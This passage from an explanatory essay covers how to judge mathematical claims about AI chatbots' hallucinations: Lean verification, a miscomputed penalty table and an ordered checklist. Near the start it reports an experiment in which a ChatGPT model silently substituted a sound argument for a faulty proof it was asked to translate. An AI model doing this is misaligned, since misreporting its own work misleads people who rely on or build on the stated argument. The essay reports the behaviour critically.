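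The translation may contain a different argument from the original. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *A new study reveals that AI can produce computer-verified mathematical proofs*, describes an experiment by the mathematicians Alexander Bastounis, Fabian Circelli and Anders Hansen. They gave a ChatGPT model a true statement with a faulty proof and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. The model silently replaced the faulty argument with a sound one, which Lean accepted. They also found discrepancies between OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and its Lean version. (Hetzscholdt's post is signed "by ChatGPT-6", so anyone who needs the details should go to the mathematicians' own paper, *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*.)

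A replaced argument does no harm if you only want to know whether the theorem is true, because Lean has still checked a proof of it. The replacement matters to anyone who wants to learn from the written argument or build on its intermediate results.

A worse problem arises if the proved statement differs from the advertised one. Someone could translate the diagonal argument of Xu and colleagues into Lean, with "I don't know" counted as a hallucination, and Lean would rightly accept it. It would also accept a correct proof that learning from arbitrary data is intractable, even if the file called the data "human behaviour", because names don't affect whether a proof is valid. In both cases Lean would confirm that the conclusion follows from the definitions, which the critics never seriously disputed. They object that the definitions don't match what people care about, and people still have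 to judge that.

### Two or three?

A non-specialist can check some claims with a calculator. For a confidence threshold t, Kalai and colleagues set the penalty for a wrong answer at t/(1 − t) points. Their 2025 preprint lists penalties of 1, 2 and 9 for thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, but the formula gives 3 for 0.75, not 2.

The middle figure is wrong. It should be 0.75 / 0.25 = 3, as in the *Nature* version. With a penalty of 2, a model that is 70% confident can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1 points from answering, so its best strategy would be to answer even though the instruction tells it to abstain below 75%.

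The slip is in an illustration that none of the theorems uses, so it's no reason to distrust them. A reader who finds an error like this can then check whether anything later in the paper depends on the wrong number.

### What to do, and in what order

It makes sense to begin with the checks that depend least on trust:

1. Find the paper and the theorem behind the claim. If the speaker can't name them, treat the claim as an opinion.
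2. Compare the claim with the theorem's definitions and conditions.
3. Try the argument on something you already understand, such as a program that always says "I don't know", a calculator, or a task that computers obviously perform. If there is a formula, put numbers into it.
4. Look for a critic who objects to a particular step, and for a reply. Note what both sides accept.
5. Find out who has checked the proof independently. Then ask separately who has shown that real chatbots meet its conditions.
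6. Use credentials, interests and the place of publication last, mainly to decide whose explanation to read first.

Often this won't settle the question, and then the theorem shouldn't change your opinion much in either direction. If you can't connect the proof to chatbots, it gives you no reason to believe that they must fail, though a gap in the proof is no reason to believe that they will succeed either.

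Many practical decisions don't depend on which experts are right. Someone who wants a chatbot to find references can check a random sample of 50 that it provides. If all 50 are real, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of the references it gives to similar requests are invented. If five are invented, every reference needs checking.
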